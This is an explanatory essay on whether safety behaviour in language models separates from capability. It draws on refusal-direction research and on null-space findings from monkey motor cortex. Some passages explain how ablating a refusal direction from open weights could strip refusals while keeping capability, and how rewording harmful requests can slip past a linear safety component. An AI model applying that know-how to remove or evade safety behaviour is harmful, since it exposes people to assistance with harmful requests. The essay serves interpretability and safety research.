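# Whether safety behaviour in language models can be separated from capability, and what null-space theory implies

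## What would it mean for safety behaviour to be separable from capability?

Developers build a large language model, a program that predicts text, in stages. In pre-training, an algorithm adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts the next word well across an enormous collection of documents. This stage produces most of the model's capability, which here means how well it does on benchmarks of ordinary tasks such as mathematics, coding and factual questions. Safety training comes afterwards and teaches the model to behave acceptably, which includes refusing harmful requests, such as a request for help with a crime. Pre-training does not teach the model to refuse such requests.

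Researchers disagree about whether safety can be separated from capability in a trained model. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, traced refusal in 13 open chat models to one direction in each model's internal space. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for a set of directions specific to safety and found none. If safety is separable, developers may be able to avoid the alignment tax, which is the loss of capability that safety training causes, but anyone who has the weights may also be able to remove the safety behaviour and keep a fully capable model.

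### How a transformer computes with vectors

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. A vector here is just a list of numbers. Its length is the width of the model: 4,096 for the smallest Llama 2 model and 12,288 for GPT-3, by the figures that Luisto (2025), in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, collects. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP works on each token's vector separately. For a token with vector x, a layer computes:

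x̃ = x + Attention(x and the vectors before it)

x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

The plus signs matter most because they mean that each of the two parts computes something from the vector and adds the result to it instead of replacing it. This running vector is called the residual stream. An article on the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability research, describes each part as reading from the stream through a linear projection and writing back by addition. At any depth, the stream is therefore roughly the token's starting vector plus everything that earlier parts have written (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model converts the scores into probabilities.

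All parts of the model share one channel, but a given part may respond to only some of the directions in it. Anything along the other directions has no direct effect on that part. Safety and capability might therefore be able to share a model without disturbing each other.

Safety behaviour could be separable from capability in activation space or in weight space. Activation space contains the vectors that a model computes for each input, and weight space contains the fixed numbers it uses to compute them. For the smallest Llama 2 model, activation space has 4,096 dimensions at each layer and weight space has about seven billion. Safety training changes the weights, and the safety update is the weights after training minus the weights before it. Ponkshe and colleagues compute one such difference for the whole alignment process, which also teaches a model to follow instructions, and another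 for fine-tuning on safe responses alone.

Whether safety behaviour is separable from capability in a model's activations does not determine whether it is separable in the weights, or vice versa. Refusal might lie along a single direction in the activations even though safety training slightly changed millions of weights that the model also uses for mathematics.

### Directions, projections and null spaces

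The dot product of two vectors a and b is the sum of the products of their matching entries, a·b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … . The length |a| of a vector is the square root of a·a, and a direction is a vector of length 1. Dividing a·b by both lengths gives the cosine of the angle between a and b, which is 1 when they point the same way, −1 when they point opposite ways and 0 when they are orthogonal (at right angles). A subspace, such as a line or plane through the origin, consists of all the vectors that can be built by scaling and adding a chosen set of directions. The projection of x onto a direction r is (r·x)r, the part of x that lies along r.

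In a toy model with three dimensions instead of 4,096, suppose the activation on some prompt is x = (2, 1, 3) and the refusal direction is r = (0, 0, 1). In a real model, Arditi and colleagues obtain this direction by subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. Capability in the toy model depends on a readout w = (1, 1, 0), a fixed vector whose dot product with the activation gives a number that later computation uses. Here w·x = 2 + 1 + 0 = 3.

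Now remove the refusal component. This is directional ablation, an experiment that subtracts the projection and observes what changes:

x′ = x − (r·x)r = (2, 1, 3) − 3(0, 0, 1) = (2, 1, 0)

The capability readout is still 3. Suppose instead that the readout had been (1, 1, 0.5). Before ablation it gives 2 + 1 + 1.5 = 4.5, and afterwards it gives 3, so a third of the signal has gone. In general,

w·x′ = w·x − (w·r)(r·x)

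The damage to this readout from ablating the refusal direction is how strongly the readout responds to that direction multiplied by how much of that direction the activation contains. If either is zero, ablation does not damage the readout.

The null space of a matrix is the set of inputs that the matrix maps to zero, so adding any of them to another input does not change the output. The readout (1, 1, 0) can be treated as a matrix with one row. Its null space is the plane of vectors whose first two entries sum to zero, which includes the refusal direction. The null space of the readout (1, 1, 0.5) is a different plane, which does not include it. Real capabilities involve many readouts at once, and a change along a direction leaves them all unaffected only if that direction is orthogonal to every row. Each additional independent row reduces the null space by one dimension. In the toy model,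 three independent readouts would leave only the zero vector in the null space, so any change along the refusal direction would alter at least one readout.

### Three kinds of separability

Safety behaviour could be separable from capability in three senses, and one can easily hold when another does not. Geometric separability means that the directions linked to safety are nearly orthogonal to those linked to capability, which researchers test by measuring the angles between them. Causal separability means that intervening to change one behaviour leaves the other unchanged, which researchers can only learn by intervening and then running the benchmarks. Separability in training means that developers can teach safety by changing a model's weights without changing its capability.

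Ablating refusal can change a capability even when the refusal direction is exactly orthogonal to the capability readout, because a later layer can carry the refusal component into the entries that the readout uses. For example, if the toy model has a second layer that adds a third of the third entry to the first, the activation (2, 1, 3) becomes (3, 1, 3), and a capability readout of (1, 1, 0) after that layer gives 4. Ablating refusal before the second layer changes the activation to (2, 1, 0), so the layer adds nothing and the readout gives 3.

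The same thing happens in real models. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for a second refusal direction constrained to be orthogonal to the usual one. They ablated one direction on 128 harmful instructions and measured the activations' cosine with the other at each layer. Whichever direction they ablated, the activations aligned less with the other in the later layers. They therefore propose a stricter standard, representational independence, under which ablating either direction must leave the activations' cosine with the other unchanged at every layer. The test compared two refusal directions and did not measure capability. But activations along a capability direction pass through the same layers, so ablating a refusal direction could change them too, even if the two directions are orthogonal.

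Values along two orthogonal directions can still depend on each other. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) proves this with vectors spread evenly over a sphere. The vectors all have the same length, so a large value along one direction limits how large the value along any orthogonal direction can be.

Causal separability can also hold without geometric separability. The earlier readout (1, 1, 0.5) is not orthogonal to refusal, but if ordinary prompts produce activations like (2, 1, 0), with no component along the refusal direction, ablation removes nothing and benchmark results stay the same. Results may stay the same even when ablation does change the activations. If a correct answer's score falls from 4.5 to 3 while the runner-up's is 2, the model still gives the correct answer. Causal results therefore always depend on the prompts and the measure used.

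For separability in training, let the readout (1, 1, 0) be the toy model's score for answering a request, and let safety training add (0, 0, −1) to it. An ordinary activation (2, 1, 0) scores 3 before and after. A harmful request with activation (2, 1, 3) drops from 3 to 0, and the model declines. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) gives the general algebra. Write W₀ for the original weights and ΔW for the safety update, and split an input into the part x₀ that W₀ responds to and the part x_Δ that ΔW responds to. If the two sets of input directions are orthogonal, then

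(W₀ + ΔW)x = W₀x₀ + ΔWx_Δ

and neither matrix acts on the other's part. If the sets overlap, the cross terms W₀x_Δ and ΔWx₀ come back, and they are the interference.

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) draws the boundary in weight space instead. It takes a few small datasets for skills such as reasoning and coding and computes the gradient of the loss on each, which is the direction in weight space that increases the model's error fastest. The span of these gradients is the capability subspace. With M datasets, it has at most M dimensions, out of billions. An update orthogonal to this subspace protects the chosen tasks, but only while the weights stay close to where the gradients were computed, so the method recomputes the subspace during training.

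Safety behaviour can be separable from capability in training but not under a later intervention. Suppose that safety training adds a new refusal readout, (1, 0, 0), which triggers only at unusually high values, and leaves every existing weight alone, so capability is unchanged. The first entry also feeds the capability readout, so anyone who disables refusal by deleting that entry cuts capability on (2, 1, 3) from 3 to 1. A model would be in this position if it recognised dangerous chemistry questions using the same features it uses to answer chemistry questions.

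The reverse case is just as easy to construct. Suppose a training run creates a clean refusal direction in the third entry but also changes the capability readout from (1.2, 1, 0) to (1, 1, 0). Its output on (2, 1, 3) falls from 3.4 to 3, which is an alignment tax. Ablating refusal afterwards leaves the output at 3, so it neither reduces capability further nor restores what was lost in training. A different training method might have avoided the loss.

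### Why near-orthogonality is weak evidence

Two arbitrary directions in a 4,096-dimensional space are usually almost at right angles, which would be a coincidence in three dimensions. The cosine of two random directions in d dimensions averages zero and has a typical size of 1/√d. For d = 4,096 that is 1/64, or about 0.016, which corresponds to an angle of roughly 89 degrees. A space of d dimensions has room for only d exactly orthogonal directions, but the number of nearly orthogonal ones can grow exponentially with d, as *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) explains. A cosine of 0.02 between a refusal direction and some "mathematics direction" is therefore close to what chance would produce, and is very little evidence that safety behaviour can be separated from capability.

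*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* shows how orthogonality can mislead. Earlier work had found that related concepts, such as "animal" and the step from "animal" to "mammal", occupy orthogonal directions in a language model, and interpreted this as structure the model had learned. But joy also came out orthogonal to sadness in the same analysis, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. The same pattern appeared for categories of random, unrelated objects and for an untrained matrix of random numbers. It came partly from rescaling the data beforehand, which pushes vectors apart, and otherwise from the large number of dimensions.

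Whole subspaces need a score of their own. Ponkshe and colleagues choose, for each subspace, a set of mutually orthogonal directions that spans it. They take the dot product of every direction in one set with every direction in the other, square these, add them up and divide by the smaller of the two dimensions:

overlap = (sum of squared dot products) / min(k₁, k₂)

The score is 0 if the subspaces are orthogonal and 1 if one contains the other. The chance level follows from the previous paragraphs. A squared dot product between random directions averages 1/d, and there are k₁k₂ of them, so the expected overlap is k₁k₂/d divided by the smaller dimension, which leaves

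expected overlap = max(k₁, k₂) / d

Random subspaces of 40 and 100 dimensions in a space of 4,096 should have an overlap score of about 0.024. If the larger subspace had 2,048 dimensions, the score expected by chance would be 0.5. An overlap score therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the dimensions involved. The same is true of angles between subspaces. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) found a mean angle of about 88.7 degrees between small random subspaces in a residual stream of about 4,000 dimensions.

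However, a model's own vectors are not distributed like random vectors. Luisto computed the cosine between the starting vectors of every pair of tokens and found mostly positive values, averaging 0.27 in GPT-2 and 0.53 in DistilBERT. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) used 128 unrelated Wikidata entities and traced a similar bias in several models to a dominant direction that all the representations share. A difference of averages, like the refusal direction, cancels a constant offset of this kind, but not the tendency of activations to vary far more along some directions than others. If nearly all the variation fell evenly within 100 of the 4,096 dimensions, two random directions within those 100 dimensions would have a typical cosine of 0.1, and an observed cosine of 0.03 would be smaller than chance usually gives.

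Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the cosine between two activation directions depends on the choice of coordinates. Stretching or shearing the space can make orthogonal directions no longer orthogonal. Inside an attention head, one can rewrite the weights in this way without changing any output, so angles measured there are not facts about what the model computes. The dot product between a readout and an activation direction does not depend on the coordinates, because the readout changes to compensate when they change. Whether refusal lies in the null space of a capability readout is therefore a better-posed question than whether a "safety direction" and a "capability direction" are orthogonal.

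A fair control has to match the dimensions of the real subspaces and draw its random directions from the model's own activations or weight changes. For weights, Ponkshe and colleagues use both a random matrix of the same shape as the safety update and a random selection of the update's own principal directions. The control should also include comparisons unrelated to safety. In their experiments, every pair of updates overlapped more than expected by chance, including pairs without a safety update, so an above-chance score between safety and mathematics does not by itself show that the two are unusually entangled. The equivalent control for a causal claim is to ablate random directions drawn in the same way and measure how much the benchmark scores change.

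Neuroscience offers a model of how to test for separability. In *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex*, Elsayed, Lara and colleagues (2016) tested whether a monkey's brain activity occupies different subspaces when the monkey prepares to reach and when it moves. They compared the measured alignment with that of random subspaces drawn from the covariance of the recordings, and found that the real subspaces were closer to orthogonal. The two subspaces were still linked, because a simple linear map could predict activity in the movement subspace from earlier activity in the preparatory one.

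## How can motor cortex be active without causing movement?

Motor cortex is the part of the brain's surface that helps drive the muscles during voluntary movement. Much of what neuroscientists know about it comes from monkeys trained to delay a reach. A target appears, and the monkey keeps its hand still for up to about a second until it gets a cue to move. Electrodes record from primary motor cortex and from dorsal premotor cortex just in front of it, both of which send fibres to the spinal cord. During the delay, neurons in both areas fire at rates that depend on where the monkey is about to reach, yet the arm muscles stay quiet.

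In the experiment described at the end of the previous section, Elsayed and colleagues recorded 127 neurons in one monkey and 98 in another. Most were active both while the monkey prepared a reach and while it made the reach, but their preferences changed between the two periods. A neuron that fired most while the monkey prepared a rightward reach, for example, rarely fired most during that reach. This conflicts with the simplest form of what used to be the standard explanation, that delay activity is a weaker version of movement activity, too weak to set off the muscles.

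### Activity that cancels at the muscle

Suppose the signal to a muscle is the sum of two neurons' firing rates. If both neurons fire at 5, the signal is 10. If the first rises to 8 and the second falls to 2, both rates have changed but the signal is still 10. If the first rises to 8 while the second stays at 5, the signal rises to 13.

Any change in the pair splits into a part along (1, 1), which is output-potent because it changes the sum, and a part along (1, −1), which is output-null because it leaves the sum unchanged. The move from (5, 5) to (8, 5) is (3, 0), which equals (1.5, 1.5) + (1.5, −1.5), and only the first part affects the muscle. The move from (5, 5) to (8, 2) is (3, −3), which is entirely output-null. The null-space arithmetic is the same as in the previous section, with neurons in place of a language model's activations.

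In a real arm, cortical activity can cancel in far more ways. Hennig, Golub and colleagues (2018) point out in *Constraints on neural redundancy* that about thirty muscles move the arm and hand, while the motor areas of the cortex contain millions of neurons. If the input to each muscle is roughly a weighted sum of cortical activity, most of the possible changes in that activity are output-null. The monkey could then prepare a reach without moving, even with the connection to the muscles fully open, as long as the preparatory activity stayed within patterns that cancel.

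Kaufman and colleagues (2014) tested this idea in monkeys that made straight and curved reaches after a delay. Lebedev (2017), in *Cortical activity in the null space*, a critical commentary that borrows its title from their paper, sets out the method. They first reduced the recordings to principal components, the patterns across neurons that account for most of the variation. Then they used the movement period to fit a linear readout:

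X_i(t) = Σ_j W_ij N_j(t)

Here N_j is the strength of component j, X_i is the electrical activity of muscle i, and the weights W_ij are the values that best predict muscle activity from neural activity. They then applied the same weights to neural activity during the delay. The predicted muscle activity was close to zero even though the neurons were active, and most of the variance in the delay activity lay in the null space of W. They also fitted a readout from premotor cortex to primary motor cortex to test whether the same cancellation limits what one cortical area passes to the next.

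Lebedev points out that an older method uses the same equation but gives a different answer. In the 1980s Georgopoulos and colleagues gave each neuron an arrow in space, scaled it by the neuron's firing rate and added the arrows up. In a similar delayed task, the summed arrow already pointed towards the coming reach during the delay, so at least some of the preparatory activity was potent for that readout. However, Kaufman's readout predicts muscle activity, while Georgopoulos's predicts a direction in space. Kaufman's monkeys also had to look at the centre of the screen until the cue, while Georgopoulos's could look where they liked, and gaze and attention both affect firing in these areas. Part of the apparent null space could reflect where Kaufman's monkeys were looking. Alternatively, Georgopoulos's monkeys could have been staring at the target during both the delay and the reach, which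 would make activity in the two periods look more alike than it is. Lebedev suggests making the monkeys hold the same gaze throughout the reach, which would help settle the matter.

A more basic objection is that the regression weights may not reflect direct connections, since a neuron can correlate with a muscle because both receive a common input. Lebedev notes that decoders fitted to one kind of movement, such as forward walking, typically fail on a very different one, such as backward walking. A near-zero output during the delay could mean that the activity cancels, or only that weights fitted during movement no longer apply. Lebedev grants that this would not readily explain why the null-space activity was so strong.

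Elsayed and colleagues avoided the problem, because their main comparison, between the preparatory and movement subspaces, did not involve muscles. How similarly two neurons responded during preparation barely predicted how similarly they responded during movement a few hundred milliseconds later (R² of 0.11 in one monkey and 0.09 in the other, where 1 would be perfect prediction). The ten dimensions that captured most of the preparatory activity captured very little of the movement activity, and vice versa.

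This is a stronger result than Kaufman's. Preparation avoided nearly all the dimensions that movement uses, including the many output-null ones, which do not drive the muscles and so were available for preparation. Existing models had not predicted this. Elsayed and colleagues simulated four, and in all of them the preparatory and movement dimensions overlapped more than in the monkeys, including the three that kept the arm still by confining preparation to a null space. From two preparatory dimensions before the cue, the linear map between the two subspaces predicted the later state of four movement dimensions with an R² of 0.95 in one monkey and 0.97 in the other.

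### When the experimenter chooses the readout

Hennig and colleagues addressed the objection about weights by using a brain-computer interface, which turns recorded neural activity into cursor movement. The experimenters write the readout themselves, so they know exactly which activity is null. Three monkeys steered a cursor to eight targets using the activity of 85 to 94 recorded units in primary motor cortex. The researchers found the ten dimensions that captured the main patterns of activity shared among the units and used two of them to set the cursor's horizontal and vertical velocity. The other eight were output-null by construction.

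Only two of the ten dimensions of neural activity moved the cursor, so the researchers tested six hypotheses about activity in the other eight, the null dimensions. In each session, the monkey first used an intuitive mapping from neural activity to cursor velocity, then learned a second mapping with different potent dimensions. The researchers derived predictions mostly from data on the first mapping and tested them on the second. Each prediction had to match the observed cursor movements and stay within realistic firing rates. They measured error on a scale from 0%, where the predicted and observed distributions were identical, to 100%, where they did not match at all.

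| Hypothesis | Predicted null activity for a given cursor movement | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal Firing | The pattern that needs the fewest spikes | 73.2% |
| Uncontrolled-uniform | Any pattern within the neurons' normal range, all equally likely | 56.6% |
| Minimal Deviation | The pattern closest to a fixed baseline | 30.9% |
| Uncontrolled-empirical | A random draw from all activity seen under the first mapping | 23.8% |
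| Persistent Strategy | The pattern used for the same direction before, corrected only where the cursor requires it | 17.4% |
| Fixed Distribution | Whatever accompanied the same potent activity under the first mapping | 13.4% |

Because the data were limited, even a correct hypothesis would have had an error of about 7%. The Fixed Distribution hypothesis did best in 41 of 42 sessions. Saving energy did not explain the null activity, and neither did the idea that the brain leaves this activity uncontrolled because it has no effect on the task.

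Fixed Distribution implies that null and potent activity are coupled. In the two-neuron example, a sum of 10 would nearly always come with a pattern close to (8, 2), and a sum of 6 with one close to (3, 3), although many other pairs would drive the muscle equally well. Some coupling is unavoidable because firing rates cannot fall below zero. A sum of 2, for example, allows only patterns between (0, 2) and (2, 0). But the Uncontrolled-uniform hypothesis already accounts for such limits, and its predictions still missed by more than half.

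The most direct check measured the variance of neural activity along dimensions that controlled the cursor under the first mapping but had no effect under the second. This variance fell only slightly, about as the Fixed Distribution hypothesis predicted. It should have collapsed if the brain suppresses useless activity, or grown if the brain stops correcting variation that no longer matters.

Null activity could not move the cursor, so this coupling cannot come through the readout. It must arise in the circuits that produce the activity, which apparently can't vary one dimension without changing others. So although a change confined to the null space will not affect the output, the brain may not be able to make such a change. Hennig and colleagues suggest that the coupling could limit an animal's ability to plan its next movement without disturbing the current one.

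It is less clear how far this result extends, because the monkeys had only an hour or two with each new mapping, and longer practice might loosen the coupling. The experiment also covered only ten dimensions of neural activity and a two-dimensional output, and a moving arm involves more of both. But the monkeys' arms stayed still throughout, so all the activity that steered the cursor was output-null for the arm, which supports the basic claim that motor cortex can be very active without causing movement.

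### What the null dimensions are for

Null activity is useful because it shapes the movement that follows. Churchland, in *Motor Networks*, compares preparatory activity to an object's starting position and velocity, which determine its later path. A trigger changes how the network evolves, and the prepared state then develops into the commands that drive the muscles. Suppose that, after the cue, the two-neuron circuit adds half the difference between the neurons to the muscle signal. The signal stays at 10 from (5, 5) but rises to 13 from (8, 2), so two states that sent the muscle the same signal during the delay lead to different movements after it.

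Churchland argues that null dimensions are essential to the computation, based partly on a model by Schimel, Kao and Hennequin. They simulated a motor cortex that drives an arm to one of eight targets and let inputs specific to the target arrive at any time, before or during the reach. The model penalised movements that were slow, premature or inaccurate, and inputs that were large or changed quickly. The total penalty was lowest when inputs came early, so preparation was the best strategy even though the modellers had not built it in. Preparation depended on inputs being able to change the network's activity without changing its immediate output, and on that activity strongly shaping later output. Churchland thinks the same strategy may work for correcting a movement, cancelling it, or stringing several together.

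The result depends on the penalty for large or fast inputs to motor cortex. Without that penalty, the inputs could control the movement as it happened. Churchland considers the penalty a reasonable assumption, because with unlimited inputs there would be no need for a motor cortex.

*Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation* (Kao, Sadabadi and Hennequin, 2021) used an earlier model to work out which features of a prepared state matter. The model is a network of 200 neurons that produces two joint torques, and its state was nudged in different directions just before movement. Nudges in some directions changed both the later neural activity and the movement. Others changed the neural activity in ways that cancelled out at the readout, and others died out almost immediately. Only about eight dimensions had much influence on the coming movement. "Null" can therefore mean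 either that a state produces no torque now or that it has no effect on later torque either. Every correct starting state in the model is null only in the first sense, because it produces no torque at the time but determines all the torque half a second later.

When feedback steered the model's network towards its starting state by correcting the errors that mattered most, preparation and movement activity became nearly orthogonal, as Elsayed and colleagues had found in monkeys. A simpler scheme that applied a constant input did not produce this separation.

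But cancellation alone did not quite hold the simulated arm still. Kao and colleagues designed the readout so that all eight starting states lay in its null space, but the network still produced small torques as it moved towards those states. Because torque changes velocity and velocity changes position, these added up to a visible drift of the hand. They set the torque to zero during preparation instead of modelling the spinal reflexes that hold posture. A real monkey may similarly need some help from the spinal cord to stay still, even if most of its preparatory activity cancels.

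Null dimensions may also help keep learned movements separate. In *Cortical preparatory activity indexes learned motor memories*, Sun, O'Shea and colleagues (2022) trained two monkeys to reach for targets. Only on reaches to one target, a device pushed the hand sideways with a force proportional to the hand's speed (a curl field), and the monkeys learned to push back.

Preparatory activity shifted in the dimensions that predicted the force of the coming reach for the trained target and its neighbours, matching the change in behaviour. It also shifted along a dimension orthogonal to these, by a similar amount for all twelve targets, including those whose reaches had not changed. When the researchers switched the field off, the monkeys' reaches and the force-related activity gradually returned to what they had been, but the uniform shift remained. The monkeys then relearned the same field faster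 than they had the first time.

The direction of the shift depended on what the monkey had learned. Fields at targets 90 degrees apart produced nearly orthogonal shifts, while opposite fields at the same target produced shifts in nearly opposite directions. Opposite fields at targets 30 degrees apart produced shifts about 127 degrees apart. The monkeys needed more than 400 trials to learn both of these fields at once, compared with fewer than 200 for either alone. When opposite fields alternated at random on a single target, the monkeys learned neither.

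Sun and colleagues conclude that the shifts may label separate motor memories and reduce interference between them. The evidence is correlational, because nobody moved the activity along the shift dimension to test whether relearning sped up. The controls are good, though. Random pushes of similar strength, which the monkeys could not learn to counter, produced no such shift, and changes in speed, posture or muscle activity did not explain the shifts. The monkeys also had not produced the shifted activity patterns before learning, which suggests that the constraints in the cursor experiment do not hold for every kind of learning. However, Sun and colleagues saw no uniform shift when monkeys learned to compensate for rotated visual feedback.

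### Gates and gain in eye movements

Preparation could also cause no movement because something blocks its output. If a gate multiplies the two-neuron sum by zero, the neurons can go from (5, 5) to (8, 8) and the muscle still receives nothing. Any pattern of activity can then occur during preparation without causing movement, even a weak copy of the pattern that produces the movement. The two explanations can be distinguished if the gate opens early, because potent activity should then cause a movement and activity that cancels in the sum should not.

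Rapid eye movements, or saccades, do have such a gate. *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement* (Darlington and Lisberger, 2020) summarises the evidence. Omnipause neurons in the brainstem hold the eyes still until preparatory activity in the cortex and midbrain builds up enough to silence them. When a blink reflex inhibits these neurons early, the preparatory activity in the midbrain has some power to move the eyes, which shows that it was not output-null.

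Smooth pursuit, the slower eye movement that follows a moving object, does not seem to use this gate. Darlington and Lisberger propose that preparation for pursuit works by changing the gain, which is how strongly the eyes respond to visual motion. Roughly, eye speed equals gain multiplied by visual motion. While the target is stationary, preparation can raise the gain to any level without moving the eyes, because the product is still zero.

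To test this, they moved a target at 5 degrees per second for 50 milliseconds while a monkey was waiting to track it. The same movement produced a larger eye response the longer the monkey had been waiting, and preparatory firing in the pursuit region of the frontal cortex rose over the same period. The response also depended on the speed the monkey expected. It averaged 3.02 degrees per second in blocks where targets usually moved fast and 2.27 in blocks where they usually moved slowly, and preparatory firing was also stronger in the fast blocks.

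They also argue against a null space for pursuit. Preparatory activity in this region predicted eye movement when there was none, which should not happen if the activity stayed in dimensions unrelated to movement. Neurons whose firing rose more during preparation also tended to respond more strongly during pursuit, though the correlation was much weaker in one monkey (0.17) than in the other (0.55). The evidence linking firing to gain is mainly correlational, and the neural and behavioural measurements came from separate experiments on the same two monkeys. Even so, it is hard to maintain that the brain generally prepares movements through output-null activity. Kaufman and colleagues acknowledged that the eyes may work differently from the arm.

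The null-space account of reaching does not eliminate switches, because something still has to move the activity out of the preparatory dimensions when the cue arrives. Elsayed and colleagues used an explicit all-or-nothing switch for this in a simple model built to illustrate their findings, but they did not know how a realistic network would do it. Their switch acts between two patterns of cortical activity, whereas the gate for saccades acts between the cortex and the muscles.

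### Newer tests in mice and a robot arm

The same separation appears beyond the motor cortex of monkeys. In *Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making*, Khilkevich, Lohse and colleagues (2024) recorded more than 15,000 units across 51 brain regions in 15 trained mice. The mice watched a pattern drift at a fluctuating speed and licked a spout when they detected a lasting increase in speed. Any earlier lick or step on the running wheel ended the trial, so the mice had to weigh what they saw while keeping still.

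For each region, the researchers found the dimensions of activity that best matched activity in the brainstem nuclei that drive licking, and treated the dimensions orthogonal to these as movement-null. Before a lick, activity lay mainly in the null dimensions in every region where the match was good enough to analyse. Null activity dropped sharply just after the lick began, as activity moved into the movement dimensions almost simultaneously across the brain. Brief increases in the pattern's speed pushed activity along the main null dimension in most regions beyond the early visual system, and two increases in quick succession pushed it further. Evidence for a decision could therefore build up in the same dimensions as preparation for a lick without making the mouse lick.

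Lebedev's objection applies here too, because the movement dimensions come from a statistical match to the licking nuclei rather than from known connections. The nuclei did not respond to the fluctuations in speed. Cancellation would produce this result, but so would a gate that blocks the signal before it reaches the nuclei.

Researchers can inspect every connection in an artificial network. In *Decoding Neural Population Dynamics through Robotic Analog*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a recurrent network of 512 units to control a flexible robot arm with artificial muscles. They rewarded the network for reaching accurately, and it partly separated preparation from movement without being told to. The main direction of activity during preparation was close to 90 degrees from the main direction during movement, but this is weak evidence of separation because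 random directions in a 512-dimensional space are usually nearly perpendicular. Comparing the whole subspaces is more informative. Most of the angles between them fell between 30 and 90 degrees, so they were largely distinct but shared some dimensions.

Chen and colleagues also examined the network's transition from preparation to movement. During preparation, its activity flowed mostly along output-null directions. During movement, the flow turned towards output-potent directions, with no general increase in gain. When they removed the patterns of activity that contributed most to performance, the arm reached much less accurately. Those patterns were not closely aligned with the output-potent directions, so much of the computation behind the movement took place in dimensions that did not directly drive the muscles.

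## What does the null-space account predict for a language model?

A monkey can prepare a reach in output-null activity because the activity becomes output-potent once the cue arrives. Refusal can't work quite like this, because a refusal is itself an output, such as "I can't help with that", and a signal that stayed null for every later part of the model could never cause one. The safety component's effect on ordinary requests can still be null.

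This moves the null space to a different matrix. In motor cortex, the activity changes and the readout W does not respond to the change. In a language model, safety training changes the weights by ΔW, and the hope is that ordinary activations lie in the null space of ΔW:

ΔW x = 0 for every ordinary activation x

The component is then null or potent depending on the input.

A refusal signal could be null partway through the model, as long as later layers convert it into something that affects the words. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) gives an example from a task about first letters. A small classifier trained on activations from an early layer of a Llama model had the right answer among its top ten about 40% of the time. When the model's own final map to words was applied directly to the activations, the figure was under 6%, even at the best layer. The information was present, though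 this does not show that the model used it.

### A safety component that ordinary requests do not activate

In the three-dimensional toy model, suppose that ordinary requests produce activations only in the first two dimensions, such as (2, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 0). Safety training adds a component that measures the third entry, using s = (0, 0, 1), and adds a matching amount of a vector u that pushes the model towards refusing:

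ΔW x = (s·x)u

For the ordinary request (2, 1, 0), s·x is 0, so the component adds nothing. For a harmful request at (1, 0, 2), the component adds 2u and the model refuses.

Suppose the model represents another harmful request at (1, 1, 0), perhaps because someone has worded it like a routine programming question. The component adds nothing here either, so the model answers. Any linear component that gives zero on both ordinary requests must also give zero on this one, because (1, 1, 0) equals 0.4 × (2, 1, 0) + 0.2 × (1, 3, 0). Using s = (0, 1, 1) would catch the harmful request with a score of 1, but the two ordinary requests would then score 1 and 3. A nonlinear component could pick out a region around (1, 1, 0), but a null space would no longer protect the ordinary requests nearby.

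Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, deliberately built a component like this for three open chat models with seven to nine billion weights. They leave the weights unchanged and add a correction Δh to the activation h. The correction should be close to zero on benign prompts and close to the refusal direction r on harmful ones. To keep it near zero on benign prompts, they collect activations from many such prompts and find the directions along which these activations are close to zero. A projection P keeps only those directions, and they set Δ = Δ̃P, so P removes nearly all of a benign activation before Δ̃ acts on it. They then fit Δ̃ on harmful prompts so that the correction is close to r.

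Llama-3.1-8B averaged 67.1 on four benchmarks before the null-space change and 67.3 after it. The benchmarks covered mathematics, following instructions and answering safe questions that sound dangerous. When the researchers instead added r to every activation, the average fell to 29.1, and the model answered only 4% of the safe questions, down from 92.4%. The other two models lost less than two points with the null-space change.

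The method also missed some harmful requests. When they were disguised in one particular way, Llama refused 63% of them, compared with 100% when r was added to everything. Either activations like (1, 1, 0) or a poor fit of Δ̃ would explain the gap. Sheng and colleagues leave open whether the method works on larger models or on models trained to reason at length.

### The predictions

If safety training produces a component of this kind, adding it should not reduce capability, because (W + ΔW)x = Wx for every ordinary x. There may be many ways to add such a component. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) shows that whenever the activations in a layer satisfy a linear relation across a dataset, training can change one combination of weights for each unit in the next layer without affecting any output on that dataset. In the toy model, the relation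 is that the third entry is zero, so if the next layer has 100 units, the 100 weights that multiply that entry can take any values without changing the answers to ordinary requests.

Removing the component should not reduce capability either, because the output for ordinary requests was already Wx, and deleting ΔW leaves Wx. If removing refusal and nothing else lowered mathematics scores, that would therefore be evidence against the null-space account. Unchanged scores would be weaker evidence for it, because a model can give the same answers even after its activations shift.

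Both predictions hold only for the inputs and layers that someone has measured. A toxicologist's legitimate question might sit at (2, 1, 1.5), unlike anything in the sample of ordinary requests. The component would then add 1.5u, and the model may wrongly refuse to answer. Real activations also rarely leave a direction completely empty, and real matrices rarely shrink one exactly to zero. *Which the Eye Fears* (2026) calls the strict null space brittle for learned matrices and instead counts a direction as null if the matrix's response to it is below a threshold. This leaves some leakage, because even if a matrix shrinks a direction to 1% of its size, an activation of 100 along that direction still has an effect of 1.

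The predictions can also fail when other weights change, even if the safety weights stay the same. Suppose fine-tuning on an unrelated task makes an earlier layer add a little of the first entry to the third. The ordinary activation (2, 1, 0) becomes (2, 1, 0.6), and the component now pushes an ordinary request towards refusal. The same fine-tuning might move the harmful request's activation from (1, 0, 2) to (1, 1.5, 0.5), cutting the push towards refusal from 2 to 0.5. Changes to later layers matter too, because u only causes a refusal if those layers respond to it.

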